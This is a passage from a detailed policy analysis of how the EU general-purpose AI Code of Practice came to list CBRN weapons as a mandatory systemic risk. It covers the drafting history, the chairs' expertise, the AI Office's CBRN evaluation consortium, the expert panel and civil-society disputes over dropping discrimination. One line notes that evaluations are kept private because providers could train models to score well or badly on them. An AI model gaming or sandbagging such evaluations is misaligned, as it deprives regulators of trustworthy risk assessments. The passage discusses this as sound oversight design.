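The move also changed which risks required risk tiers. Under the second draft, signatories had to define tiers for every systemic risk they identified, including a tier at which the risk would be unacceptable. The third draft made tiers mandatory only for the selected risks, according to the chairs' note on the changes, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*. Providers would have had to set tiers for CBRN. They could have decided that discrimination was not a systemic risk, and even if they decided it was, they would not have had to set tiers for it.

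The law firm Gilbert + Tobin paraphrases the drafters as reasoning that other firms put general-purpose models to many uses the developer does not know about, so those firms should be responsible for fundamental rights. The paraphrase describes the change too broadly, because it presents fundamental rights as a whole as having left the mandatory list in March. Privacy and surveillance had been outside that list since November, and discrimination was the only separate entry on rights that was removed.

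CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) offers a different explanation, inferred from the draft, that the chairs read the Act narrowly and kept only risks that result directly from high-impact capabilities, the abilities that set the most advanced models apart. The December text gives this some support because it attributed discrimination to "model propensities", meaning tendencies in how a model behaves, and a weak model can be as biased as a strong one. Discrimination would therefore have been the hardest of the five to defend under the Act's requirement that a systemic risk be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models.

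The two explanations are compatible, and CBRN risk fits both. The danger grows with what a model knows and can explain. The model also gives this information directly to the user, with no bank or employer in between whose decisions a regulator could check instead.

Tech Policy Press points to a more political motive, citing an anonymous participant who described a need to reduce the requirements on AI companies so that Europe would not miss out on innovation. That may well have influenced how many risks stayed on the list, but it does not explain why the chairs dropped discrimination and kept manipulation, which is also hard to measure and affects fundamental rights.

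### What the chairs said about their choices

The chairs never published a specific justification for including CBRN. In their opening statement to the first draft, they explain only in general terms that they put the Act first, including its instruction to take international approaches into account, and also drew on the research literature. One of their drafting principles does support including CBRN. It calls for stricter measures for "more significant risks or uncertain risks of severe harm", and a biological attack with an AI model's help is a clear example of an uncertain risk of severe harm.

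In the same draft, the chairs asked participants what criteria should decide whether a risk is systemic and which risks to add to the list first. They did not ask which risks to remove. They expected to extend the list, but it shrank by a third over the next four months.

In December the drafters answered the question about criteria, and called this their main change to the taxonomy. They also warned that they had had little time since the first round of comments and "simply may not have addressed" some unchanged passages yet. The fact that CBRN stayed in the second draft is therefore poor evidence that anyone had examined and approved the entry.

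The AI Office opened the December taxonomy with a warning. It argued that systemic risk is a basic concept of the Act and has to mean the same for all providers, including those that do not sign the Code, so the list of risks and some of the criteria "might ultimately be better placed" in guidelines from the AI Office. Had that happened, the Commission would have decided which risks were mandatory, and the chairs would have lost the part of the Code that mattered most for CBRN. The list stayed in the Code, and neither the AI Office nor the chairs have publicly explained why.

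The explanations that came with the third draft were mostly about its form. In the summary file of the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs described a shorter set of commitments, with 16 for models with systemic risk, and said they had dropped numerical performance indicators. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) credits the improvements to feedback on the second draft without linking any change to any group. The July statement by the chairs of the safety chapter, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, was even briefer and mentioned "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" without saying what they were.

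### The four parts of Appendix 1

The first draft covered the types, nature and sources of systemic risk under separate headings. Appendix 1 of the final chapter keeps that division and puts the mandatory risks in a separate fourth part. CBRN is relevant to all four parts.

Appendix 1.1 sets out five types of risk, which the chairs took from the Act's definition of systemic risk: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then gives examples that a provider might consider under these types, such as major accidents, threats to critical infrastructure, and harm to privacy or democratic processes. Discrimination was eventually placed among these examples too.

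Appendix 1.2 gives three essential characteristics of a systemic risk, again from the Act. The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale along the value chain. Six further characteristics count in favour of treating a risk as systemic, but none is required. The risk may grow with a model's capabilities or with how widely people use it. It may materialise quickly, set off other harms, be difficult or impossible to reverse, or have an asymmetric impact, where a few people or events cause disproportionate damage.

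Appendix 1.3 groups sources of risk into capabilities (what a model can do), propensities (how it tends to behave) and affordances (the circumstances of its use, such as its access to tools or how easily its safeguards can be removed). "CBRN capabilities" are listed under capabilities, next to other abilities that could help someone acquire or spread weapons.

Appendix 1.4 names the four specified systemic risks, which the chairs have already decided are systemic. For any other risk, a signatory starts from the broad types in Appendix 1.1, as ALLAI describes, and uses Appendices 1.2 and 1.3 to help determine whether the risk is systemic for its model.

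CBRN thus appears twice, once as a capability and once as a risk. A model's ability to explain why a virus culture failed, for example, is a capability. The risk also depends on who can use the model, whether its safeguards hold, and what else an attacker would need. A provider can therefore find the capability in its tests and still conclude, with evidence, that the risk is acceptable.

### Why CBRN fits the criteria, and where it fits less well

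A biological attack meets nearly all of the characteristics in Appendix 1.2. The harm is rapid, because an infectious agent can spread faster than health authorities can develop a vaccine. It cascades, because each infected person can infect others, and a large outbreak can overwhelm hospitals and disrupt trade. Deaths are irreversible, and a pathogen that establishes itself in a population may never disappear. The impact is also highly asymmetric, since one small group could cause it. Dependence on reach is less obvious because a single user is enough, but a model with millions of users is more likely to have one who would attempt an attack.

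Discrimination fits the same criteria much less well. It usually builds up over many separate decisions, at least some of which a court or regulator can correct, and the harm becomes large through widespread use rather than a single event. But the chairs selected discrimination in December, when they were already using speed, cascading effects, irreversibility and asymmetry as criteria, so those criteria alone cannot explain why it was later removed. The chairs must have given more weight to something else, most likely the requirement of a link to high-impact capabilities.

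The second draft also contained three practical criteria. Major international frameworks had to recognise the risk, a model provider had to be able to assess it, and somebody had to have shown that at least aspects of it could be assessed. CBRN meets the first because it has its own item in the G7 code. There was some existing practice to support the other two. The chairs' November list of evaluation methods included human uplift studies and "proxy evaluations for classified materials", which are stand-in tests for knowledge too sensitive to include in an ordinary test.

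METR's template suggests three public benchmarks for this risk: the chemistry and biology parts of WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge; BioLP-bench, which tests understanding of laboratory protocols; and LAB-Bench, which covers biology research. But it warns that there is no "clear mapping" from scores on them to real-world harm. A provider can measure its model's knowledge of biology much more easily than how much that knowledge would help an attacker. The December criteria required only that methods "exist or can reasonably be developed", and CBRN meets that requirement partly because it is so undemanding.

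The essential characteristic that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities is also harder to satisfy than the others, because it depends on evidence of uplift. By listing CBRN for every signatory, the chairs decided that the category as a whole satisfies it, and left each provider to assess how far that is true of its own model.

The case for inclusion also varies among the four CBRN hazards. Contagion makes biological weapons a strong case, but chemical and radiological weapons are not contagious. The main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is obtaining fissile material, which a model cannot supply. METR's threshold covers only chemical and biological weapons. It left out radiological weapons because it expected few deaths even from a successful attack. The chairs, like the G7, kept all four hazards in a single entry, so signatories must assess radiological and nuclear risk even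 if they expect to find little.

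## Biosecurity expertise among the drafters and at the AI Office

Nine people wrote the part of the Code that covers CBRN risk. Their official biographies describe careers in AI research, AI policy and technology regulation, and none mentions work on biosecurity or chemical weapons. Specialists may have advised them, since nearly 1,000 participants could comment on the drafts, but the public record does not show who did. The clearest specialist involvement came in early 2026, when the AI Office hired a group of outside organisations to help test models for CBRN risk.

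### The nine chairs

The AI Office prioritised expertise, independence, geographical diversity and gender balance when choosing the chairs, according to the Commission's announcement of 30 September 2024 (reprinted with the biographies in IEU Monitoring, 2024).

| Working group | Chair or vice-chair | Post and field |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying and assessing risk | Matthias Samwald (chair) | Medical University of Vienna; AI for science and medicine |
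| | Marta Ziosi | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative; standards for advanced AI, earlier algorithmic bias |
| | Alexander Zacherl | Independent systems designer; earlier at DeepMind and the UK AI Safety Institute |
| Reducing risk by technical means | Yoshua Bengio (chair) | Université de Montréal and Mila; deep learning |
| | Daniel Privitera | KIRA Center, Berlin; AI policy |
| | Nitarshan Rajkumar | Doctoral candidate in AI, University of Cambridge; earlier adviser to a British minister |
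| Governing risk inside companies | Marietje Schaake (chair) | Stanford University; technology policy, earlier a member of the European Parliament |
| | Markus Anderljung | GovAI; AI regulation and the governance of computing power |
| | Anka Reuel | Doctoral candidate in computer science, Stanford University; technical AI governance |

Samwald's work comes closest to biosecurity, and he chaired the group that mainly handled the list of risks. He studies how AI can speed up research and improve medicine, and how to keep such systems safe and reliable. But this is biomedical AI, a different field. A biomedical AI researcher might ask whether a model can find a promising drug, while a biosecurity specialist asks which pathogens could cause a pandemic, which production steps most people can't complete, and why past weapons programmes failed. Samwald's background would have helped him interpret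 a biological test and see how crude safeguards could hold back medicine, but it would have been less useful for judging how much a model's answers could help an attacker.

Several of the other drafters had encountered biosecurity through their work on AI. Privitera was the lead writer of the international scientific report on AI safety that Bengio led. Rajkumar co-founded the UK AI Safety Institute, which tests models for risks including chemical and biological misuse. Zacherl helped build the institute's technical research team, but he specialised in autonomous systems there.

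The Commission's paragraph-long biographies leave a lot out. Anderljung's, for example, lists a past post as deputy director of GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, but no current employer. Campos (2025), the founder of the risk-management group SaferAI, describes him as "from GovAI" in a talk, *The EU Code of Practice*. Any of the nine could likewise have experience with biology that the Commission did not mention. But the Commission wrote the biographies to show that the chairs were qualified, so it had good reason to include such experience. Campos's phrase "nine experts in AI risk management" is probably the fairest short description of them.

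### Specialists among the participants

The Commission has described the participants mostly by type. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) lists model providers, smaller companies, academics, AI safety experts, rightsholders and civil-society organisations. A biosecurity specialist could have taken part under several of these categories. The AI Office also invited public bodies from around the world that work on the risks of general-purpose models, but the Commission made them observers.

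A few organisations have confirmed that they took part, including the non-profit Partnership on AI, which did so in *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*. Campos names METR and RAND, an American research institute, as contributors. RAND is the more likely source of biosecurity expertise, because its European arm employs Sana Zakaria, who works on pandemic preparedness. But many RAND researchers work on AI rather than biology, and Campos does not say which of its staff contributed.

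Three of the best-known specialist bodies appear to have made no statement that they took part: SecureBio, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS). All three were interested in the subject. In 2024, for example, the Johns Hopkins center answered a request for information from NIST, the American standards institute, about AI and severe biological risks, and in June it released a preprint on which biological capabilities AI evaluators should prioritize.

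While the chairs were drafting, European specialists wrote to the Commission about a different policy. Sixteen people signed *Internal Security Strategy Consultation Feedback* (Acevedo-Rocha, Bächler, Bratlie and colleagues, 2025), including Zakaria, Piers Millett of IBBIS, Filippa Lentzos of King's College London, Laurent Bächler of the think tank Pour Demain, and Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain. The signatories wrote mainly about controls on biological materials. They cited the draft Code as a text that already covered CBRN risks and that the Commission could build on, and raised no objection to that coverage there.

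Their reference list credits the Code to the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an earlier Commission body that had no part in writing it. This is an odd mistake for a group that had worked closely with the chairs, so it is weak evidence that most of them had not, though one person may have compiled the references in a hurry.

Companies may have supplied some of the missing expertise. The largest developers employ biologists to test their models, and providers met the chairs in more than ten separate workshops, by Campos's count. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor corporate lobbying, found that technology companies had more access to the drafters than other participants (Euronews, 2025). No public document shows whether company biologists attended the provider workshops. If they did, they had a better chance to discuss the CBRN entry than academics who submitted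 feedback forms.

The Commission holds documents that could settle much of this. Mateus Carvalho, a researcher studying public participation in EU policy, requested them in December 2025 under the EU's rules on access to documents. The correspondence is on the website AsktheEU. In February 2026 the Commission told him which types of document it held and asked him to limit his request to 15 documents. His reply names a list of participating organisations, a list of all participants, minutes of five workshops, and 998 feedback forms on the three drafts, and gives these numbers as approximate. Of the forms, 257 came from the working group on identifying and assessing risk, where a specialist would most naturally have commented on the CBRN entry. He also asked for submissions to the consultation of summer 2024.

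The Commission later sent Carvalho 17 attachments in three messages. It may have disclosed part of this record in those attachments, but the covering messages do not describe them. Nobody appears to have published an analysis of who commented on chemical or biological risk, and the chairs cannot supply one while their confidentiality declarations are in force.

Carvalho also asked what two consulting firms, Intellera Consulting and Wavestone, had done to support the drafting. The answer matters because nine part-time experts could hardly have read hundreds of forms closely in the three weeks they had before the second draft. If consultants sorted or summarised the comments, a technical point from a single virologist could easily have been left out.

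No known biosecurity specialist was among the drafters, and nobody has publicly identified one who changed the entry on chemical and biological risk. Specialists could still have taken part without appearing in public sources.

### Whether the drafters needed specialists

The chairs could have put CBRN on the list without biosecurity expertise, because the G7 code and Recital 110 already named it. If so, the expertise would have entered earlier, through the people who advised governments in 2023 and the international scientific report. Even then it may have been limited, since the Commission's biography of Privitera describes the report's 75 co-writers as AI experts.

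The other view is that a specialist among the drafters would have produced a better entry. The chairs did not rank the four hazards, although the Johns Hopkins preprint had already argued for concentrating on the biological capabilities with the gravest consequences. They also left "significantly" undefined. Tech Policy Press points out that some commercial models trained on biological data, such as the protein model ESM3-large, fall outside the Act's research exemptions but may never face the systemic-risk duties.

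That last gap is the largest, but it is poor evidence against the chairs. The Safety and Security chapter can apply only to models that count as general-purpose under the Act, and no drafter of the Code could change the Act, however much they knew about virology.

The final wording also weakens the case that specialists were missing, because its four additions to the December entry are what one would expect from someone who knew the field. Either a specialist asked for them, or the chairs found them in specialist literature.

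The lack of a biosecurity expert among the chairs probably made little difference to whether CBRN was on the list, though it may have affected the detail. It would matter much more at the next stage, when someone has to judge how dangerous a particular model is. The chairs recognised this for providers, and the final Code asks for evaluation teams with expertise in the risk they test. The AI Office needs the same expertise to check the providers' evaluations.

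### What the AI Office bought

In 2025 the AI Office invited bids for six contracts, or lots, under the reference EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0032. The European Commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, cites Articles 89, 92 and 93 of the Act as the legal basis. These articles allow the Commission to monitor compliance, evaluate models itself, and require a provider to reduce a risk or restrict a model's availability. The AI Office wanted contractors to help with this work. *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (Werner, 2025) reports that the money comes from the EU's Digital Europe Programme and that bids were due by 25 August 2025.

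The total was €9,080,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025), a post by someone who works in EU procurement, lists the lots: €1.8 million for CBRN, €2 million for cyber offence, €1.8 million for loss of control, €1.2 million each for harmful manipulation and "sociotechnical" risks, and €1.08 million for software to test models that act on their own. The sociotechnical lot includes discrimination, so the AI Office is paying for tests of a risk that signatories do not always have to assess, because the chairs had taken it off the mandatory list that March.

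CBRN's share is €1.8 million, about a fifth of the total. That is an average of €100,000 a year for each of six organisations over three years. It would pay for a small team's time and perhaps a modest human study, but not for repeated large laboratory trials.

SamuelK wrote the post because, in his experience, EU tenders on AI tend to go to the same consultants, who know the paperwork but little about the subject. On 2 February 2026, FAR.AI announced that the AI Office had instead chosen a consortium it leads, with three members and three subcontractors, for the CBRN lot (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, 2026).

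| Organisation | Role | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | Lead | AI safety research and red-teaming, in which testers try to get dangerous help out of a model |
| SecureBio | Member | Assessment of biological threats |
| SaferAI | Member | AI governance and risk modelling |
| GovAI | Subcontractor | Threat modelling |
| Nemesys Insights | Subcontractor | Knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats |
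| Equistamp | Subcontractor | Engineering of evaluations |

The work begins with workshops, in which the consortium and the AI Office describe how someone might carry out an attack with a model's help and where the model would make a difference. They are then to derive thresholds from these scenarios, the levels of capability or risk at which the AI Office should start to worry. Such an estimate might resemble one that Campos imagines in his talk, in which a company concludes that, with certain safeguards in place, the odds of someone misusing its model to kill more than a thousand people are between 1 and 10 per cent. SaferAI has experience with such estimates, though the quantitative work Campos described in August 2025 was on cyber offence.

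The next step is to choose tests that match the scenarios. SecureBio (2026) will adapt its existing Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions and answers on virology, and write new tests for threats that current ones miss. It will also collect human baselines by giving experts the same questions, so that the AI Office can compare a model's score with theirs. The 16 specialists who wrote to the Commission in 2025 cited an early version of the virology test as evidence that AI can outperform expert virologists. Such a result shows extensive knowledge, but the AI Office also needs the scenarios and thresholds from the first step to judge the risk, which is why the notice covers both steps.

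The AI Office can also order more demanding work as needed, including red-teaming and uplift studies. The contractors are to write a standard procedure and reporting template for assessing the risk, and to brief the Commission regularly on new models, incidents and safeguards.

The consortium has more expertise in biological threats than in chemical, radiological or nuclear ones. SecureBio works on biological threats, and the only organisation that FAR.AI credits with knowledge of the other three is Nemesys Insights, a subcontractor. If biological threats are the most dangerous of the four, as the case for listing CBRN suggests, this is a sensible way to spend a small budget. But it leaves the AI Office with less outside help on chemical weapons, which can kill many people without contagion.

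As of early October 2026, none of the six appears to have announced a finished product. The February announcements describe future work, and the contract has more than two years to run. The notice also requires the new tests to be private to the Commission, because a provider could otherwise train its model to do well or badly on them. Outsiders may therefore never see much of what the consortium delivers, and will find it hard to tell whether the work is slow or just confidential.

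### Groups that worked on the Code and now help to enforce it

GovAI is the clearest case of overlap between the Code's drafters and the contractors on the CBRN lot. Anderljung, whom Campos links with GovAI, was a vice-chair for the whole drafting period, and GovAI is now a subcontractor for threat modelling. However, his working group dealt with governance inside companies, not with the list of risks, and FAR.AI does not name the people who will do GovAI's share of the work.

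Technopolis Group is a second case, on another lot. Its *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026) describes its contract on sociotechnical risk as building on its earlier work helping the AI Office prepare the Code. SaferAI's link is looser. It had published its own framework for managing AI risk. Campos says the Code largely improved on that framework and considers the Code a major success.

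People who helped write a rule may apply it as they meant it, even where the text is narrower. An organisation that has long warned of a danger may also find it hard to report that the danger is small, particularly when its next contract depends on the finding. SaferAI also has an interest on the industry side, because it advises companies and co-wrote the risk framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi.

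However, Campos says very few people know AI risk management, and the number who also understand pathogens must be smaller. If the AI Office had excluded everyone connected to the Code, it might have been left with the consultants SamuelK complained about. The contractors also only supply tests and advice. The Commission decides whether to act against a provider, and has to justify any action under the Act.

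Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl alleged conflicts of interest in the drafting, and in June 2025 they prepared a formal complaint to the European Ombudswoman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports their claim that the Commission had not responded. Their complaint predates the contracts by half a year, so it cannot have been about the CBRN consortium. Neither the Commission nor GovAI appears to have commented publicly on the newer overlap, and nobody seems to have lodged a complaint that would oblige them to. The risk looks modest compared with the need for specialists, but the AI Office could easily reduce it by publishing how it checked the bidders for conflicts.

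### The scientific panel

The Act also gives the AI Office a scientific panel that can alert it to dangerous models. The Commission took applications from 16 June to 14 September 2025 and announced the 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Members serve renewable two-year terms and advise on systemic risks and evaluation methods, among other things.

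The panel includes at least one biosecurity specialist, Cassidy Nelson, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026), which cites the Commission's announcement. Nelson had signed the 2025 letter as head of biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. The chairs' biographies mention no biosecurity expertise.

Most of the panel's known members come from AI research. Ten belong to ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning researchers (ELLIS, 2026), and the University of Cambridge says five panel members are current or former members of its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) describes the panel's experience as covering frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and societal impact, but does not mention biology. The Commission called a special meeting of the panel for 9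 October 2026 on loss of control, model monitoring and self-improving AI.

The panel also overlaps with the CBRN contract through Adam Gleave, the chief executive of FAR.AI, whom Tech Jack Solutions names as a member. Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* reports that members may not work for a model provider or have a contract with one. That rule does not exclude people with AI Office contracts. Members must publish declarations of interests, and the AI Office has to manage any conflicts. The obvious precaution would be for Gleave to stand aside if the panel reviews FAR.AI's work.

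### Staff at the AI Office

The AI Office needs staff who can judge the outside advice it receives. When the Code came out in July 2025, the chairs called for the AI Safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to reach 200. In their statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, they praised the staff but said there were too few of them and that they were constantly under deadline pressure. Nobody had the job of tracking developments at the frontier of AI, so the chairs recommended a foresight unit, along with higher pay and faster hiring, on the model of the UK institute. The contractors' briefings on new developments now meet part of the need for tracking in CBRN.

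The AI Office's staff has grown slowly. When the Commission set out its plans in May 2024, it expected the office to employ more than 140 people, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140*. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that in 2025 the office had more than 125 staff and hoped to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. At that point it had neither a head of the safety unit nor a lead scientific adviser. By June 2026 it had 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

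The most recent figure is from August 2026. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* puts the combined staff of the compliance unit and the unit for the most advanced models at 71, with about 40 more posts expected during 2027. If the Commission fills them all, the two units will have about 111 people, well short of both the 200 the chairs wanted for implementation and the 160 supervisors of general-purpose AI that Pour Demain recommends by 2030, a figure cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

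None of these counts shows how many staff know any biology or chemistry. Friederike Grosse-Holz, an early recruit to the safety unit, came from the UK institute. Some people there work on chemical and biological misuse, but her move alone does not show that she was one of them. The AI Office also has a separate unit for "AI in Health and Life Science". The Commission can call on the EU's cybersecurity agency for help with cyber risk, and Anthropic has offered that agency access to its Mythos model. The only comparable help the Commission has announced for CBRN risk is the consortium.

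## What European and British civil-society groups asked for

Civil-society groups argued hard about the Code's list of risks but published very little about its CBRN entry. That entry was in every draft, so groups worried about catastrophic risk had no need to campaign for it. Groups worried about fundamental rights wanted a longer mandatory list, and their main letters did not ask the chairs to remove CBRN. The public dispute was about discrimination, privacy and abusive images, and it peaked in the three weeks after the third draft of March 2025.

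### Groups concerned with catastrophic risk

Some groups that made no public statement on the CBRN entry may have commented on it in the unpublished feedback forms. These could include the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, the French AI safety centre CeSIA, Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the London evaluation company Apollo Research. KIRA and GovAI had less need of the forms because both had links to a vice-chair.

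The Future of Life Institute, SaferAI and Pour Demain do not appear to have published a request about the CBRN entry either. Their known positions are more general or came later. SaferAI's founder, Campos, praised the finished Code in August 2025, calling its lists of dangerous capabilities and tendencies "pretty state-of-the-art" and the four mandatory risks non-negotiable. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, an article in the online magazine AI Frontiers, also welcomed the requirement to consider specific types of risk as an advance on what companies already did. Both comments came after the Code was final, so they are not evidence of an earlier request for the entry.

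The Future Society, Pour Demain and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies how data and AI affect society, all work on the risks of advanced AI. They publicly supported a longer list of mandatory risks, signing a joint letter in late March 2025 that asked the chairs to make risks to fundamental rights mandatory again. So safety groups and rights groups were not competing for a fixed number of places on the list. A longer list would not have weakened the CBRN entry in law, although a provider with a limited testing budget might have spent less on testing for CBRN risks.

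ALLAI, a Dutch organisation better known for its work on rights, made the clearest published demand about CBRN. In *GPAI Code of Practice*, its August 2025 assessment of the final text, ALLAI objected to letting providers judge a systemic risk "acceptable". Its first example was a model shown to ease the development of CBRN materials. ALLAI could see only commercial reasons for releasing such a model, and wanted any provider that did so to demonstrate a public benefit. It cited the precautionary principle and argued that companies should not decide how much danger the public has to bear.

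The chairs did not adopt this view. Under the final chapter, providers still define their own risk tiers and decide whether a risk is acceptable. Taken literally, ALLAI's standard would be very strict, because almost any model that is good at biology makes some step in producing a pathogen easier. Whether release is reasonable depends on how much the model helps and how well its safeguards hold. ALLAI's objection to providers making that judgement is harder to answer, because they profit from the release.

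### Two studies from late 2024

Risto Uuk, a researcher at the Future of Life Institute and the Belgian university KU Leuven, led two studies relevant to the list of risks. One was a review of the academic literature on systemic risk, and the other was a survey of experts on which safety measures they thought would work.

The taxonomy that placed CBRN weapons under "warfare" came from a literature review dated 22 November 2024, six days before comments on the first draft were due. Uuk and colleagues, who included researchers from Oxford, MIT and Google, searched three academic databases and found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 after removing duplicates. Three people independently screened every title and abstract and kept 112 documents, of which 86 passed a closer check. The team used these to draw up its 13 categories of risk and a separate list of 50 sources of risk, including the ability to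 enhance pathogens and terrorists' access to powerful AI.

The team listed the categories alphabetically and did not judge how plausible or serious any of them was, so the taxonomy gives no reason to put CBRN ahead of discrimination. It is also a weak guide to what biosecurity specialists think, because the search included only documents that combined a term for AI with a phrase such as "systemic risk", "catastrophic harm" or "societal impact". The search could have missed a laboratory study of how much a chatbot helps novices, since such a study might use none of these phrases.

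The team found that systemic risks usually build up gradually, as climate change does. This fits poorly with the Code, whose chairs counted speed as a reason to treat a risk as systemic. By the team's description, discrimination is a typical systemic risk and a biological attack is an unusual one.

The expert survey in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) is more useful on CBRN. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, from the Future of Life Institute, KU Leuven, GovAI and Stanford University, invited 303 experts, and 76 (25 per cent) completed the survey. Twelve of the 76 specialised in CBRN risks and AI. Respondents who agreed to be named include Cassidy Nelson and Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, two people from SecureBio, and staff of SaferAI and the Ada Lovelace Institute. Marta Ziosi also took part, about a month before the AI Office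 announced her as a vice-chair.

The respondents rated 27 measures, such as outside audits and the filtering of dangerous requests, against four risks drawn from Recital 110:

- disruption of critical sectors
- harm to democratic processes
- CBRN risks "and other serious risks to public health and safety"
- harmful bias and discrimination

For each pair, they rated their agreement that the measure would effectively reduce the risk, on a five-point scale from "Strongly disagree" to "Strongly agree", or answered "I don't know" or "Not feasible". They then chose the ten measures they thought would work best together. The researchers told them to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised it.

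| Measure | Share who agreed it would work, lowest to highest across the four risks |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% |
| Independent audit of the model before release | 62–87% |
| Outside review of how the company tests | 63–83% |
| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51–84% |
| Risk limits set by a third party that halt development | 51–78% |

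The ranges include the CBRN category, so at least 70 per cent of respondents thought that incident reporting and assessment before release would reduce this risk. In written comments, several experts said assessment before release could be feasible for certain risks, including CBRN, but worried about bias if companies did it themselves. They were more doubtful about removing dangerous material from the training data, which would take a lot of work and might make the model less capable overall. Eight per cent of respondents thought "unlearning", which removes a harmful ability from a finished model, was not yet feasible.

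These figures need some caution because all 76 respondents rated the CBRN category, and most of them specialised in something else. The category also extended beyond weapons to public health in general. People from industry were 17.2 per cent of those invited but 7.9 per cent of those who answered. Another 29 people started the survey but did not finish it. Uuk and colleagues also warn that respondents who agreed that a measure would work did not necessarily support adopting it, because the survey left out costs.

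The survey's main limitation as evidence for the Code's list is that nobody asked the experts which risks should be on it. The survey gave discrimination the same standing as CBRN, so citing it in support of a short list would have been a misuse. It was better suited to supporting particular safeguards, such as outside scrutiny. In the third draft, the chairs did strengthen the commitment to independent assessment, including assessment before a model's release, and CDT welcomed the change. But the American companies had already promised outside testing in 2023, so the chairs may have had the idea without the survey.

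### The case against a short list

Rights groups objected to the Code's list of systemic risks from the start. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American group that took part in the drafting, asked the chairs to add "fundamental rights violations at scale" to the first draft as an explicit systemic risk. In December 2024, ALLAI's *Draft GPAI Code of Practice Feedback* (2024) also pointed to what the group considered critical omissions. During the drafting, ALLAI argued that the list should be broader because the most advanced models could endanger virtually any fundamental right. The second draft instead narrowed the entry on discrimination.

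When the third draft made even that entry optional, the objections became much louder. CDT published its analysis on 18 March 2025, a week after the draft. CAIDP complained that the text had moved "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act". The joint letter followed in the last week of March. Its 16 signatories included the child-rights organisation 5Rights, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 and several individual academics. Two prominent digital-rights organisations, EDRi and Access Now, did not sign, but this does not mean they disagreed with the letter.

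The letter *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025) asked for three kinds of risk to return to the mandatory list: violations of fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material, and intimate images made or shared without consent. Its signatories feared that providers would otherwise pick the risks they wanted to examine. Under the third draft, outside assessors had to look only at the risks a provider had identified, so a company that left out discrimination could pass an independent assessment without anyone having checked for it.

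The third draft required risk tiers only for mandatory risks, such as CBRN. Providers also had to have a process for withholding a model that reached the unacceptable tier. CDT thought this one of the best parts of the draft and wanted it to cover risks to rights as well.

The people who had negotiated the Act raised the most serious legal objection. On 25 March, Parliament's lead negotiators, from four political groups ranging from the centre-right to the Greens, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, together with Carme Artigas, who had represented the Spanish presidency. They argued that the chairs had confused the question of which models pose systemic risk with the question of which risks their providers must assess. Under the Act, whether a model poses systemic risk depends mainly on its capabilities. Once a model qualifies, they argued,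 its provider must assess all the risks the Act lists, to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, without applying a second test.

The negotiators added that EU case law reserves essential rules for the legislature, and that a voluntary code therefore could not narrow what Parliament and Council had agreed. They asked Virkkunen to reject the Code if necessary. The threat of rejection had some force because the Code needed a favourable assessment from the AI Office and the Board.

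CDT found support for the same view in Article 55 of the Act, which requires providers to report serious incidents. The Act's definition of these includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Under the chairs' approach, a provider would have to report such a breach after it happened but might never have had to look for the danger beforehand.

### How the chairs justified the change

The chairs gave several reasons for treating rights differently. One was that other laws deal with these risks better. The third draft mentioned the Act's own rules on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest digital companies. CDT went through them and found gaps in each:

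- The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Many model providers do not run one.
- The Digital Markets Act applies to companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, and does not require them to assess risks to fundamental rights.
- The AI Act's high-risk rules apply to finished systems. A firm that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model has to reduce only the risks it can reasonably deal with through its own design or information, and it usually cannot repair the model.
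- Under the GDPR, regulators decide case by case whether a model is anonymous and so outside the law.

The third draft also did not require providers to tell these firms how they had checked their training data for bias. CDT argues, essentially as advocates did in 2023 to get duties on general-purpose models into the Act, that only the developer can find and fix a defect in the model itself. CDT is convincing about the gaps but does not show that the Code was the right place to close them, since the systemic-risk duties cover only a handful of providers and would not apply to a biased smaller model.

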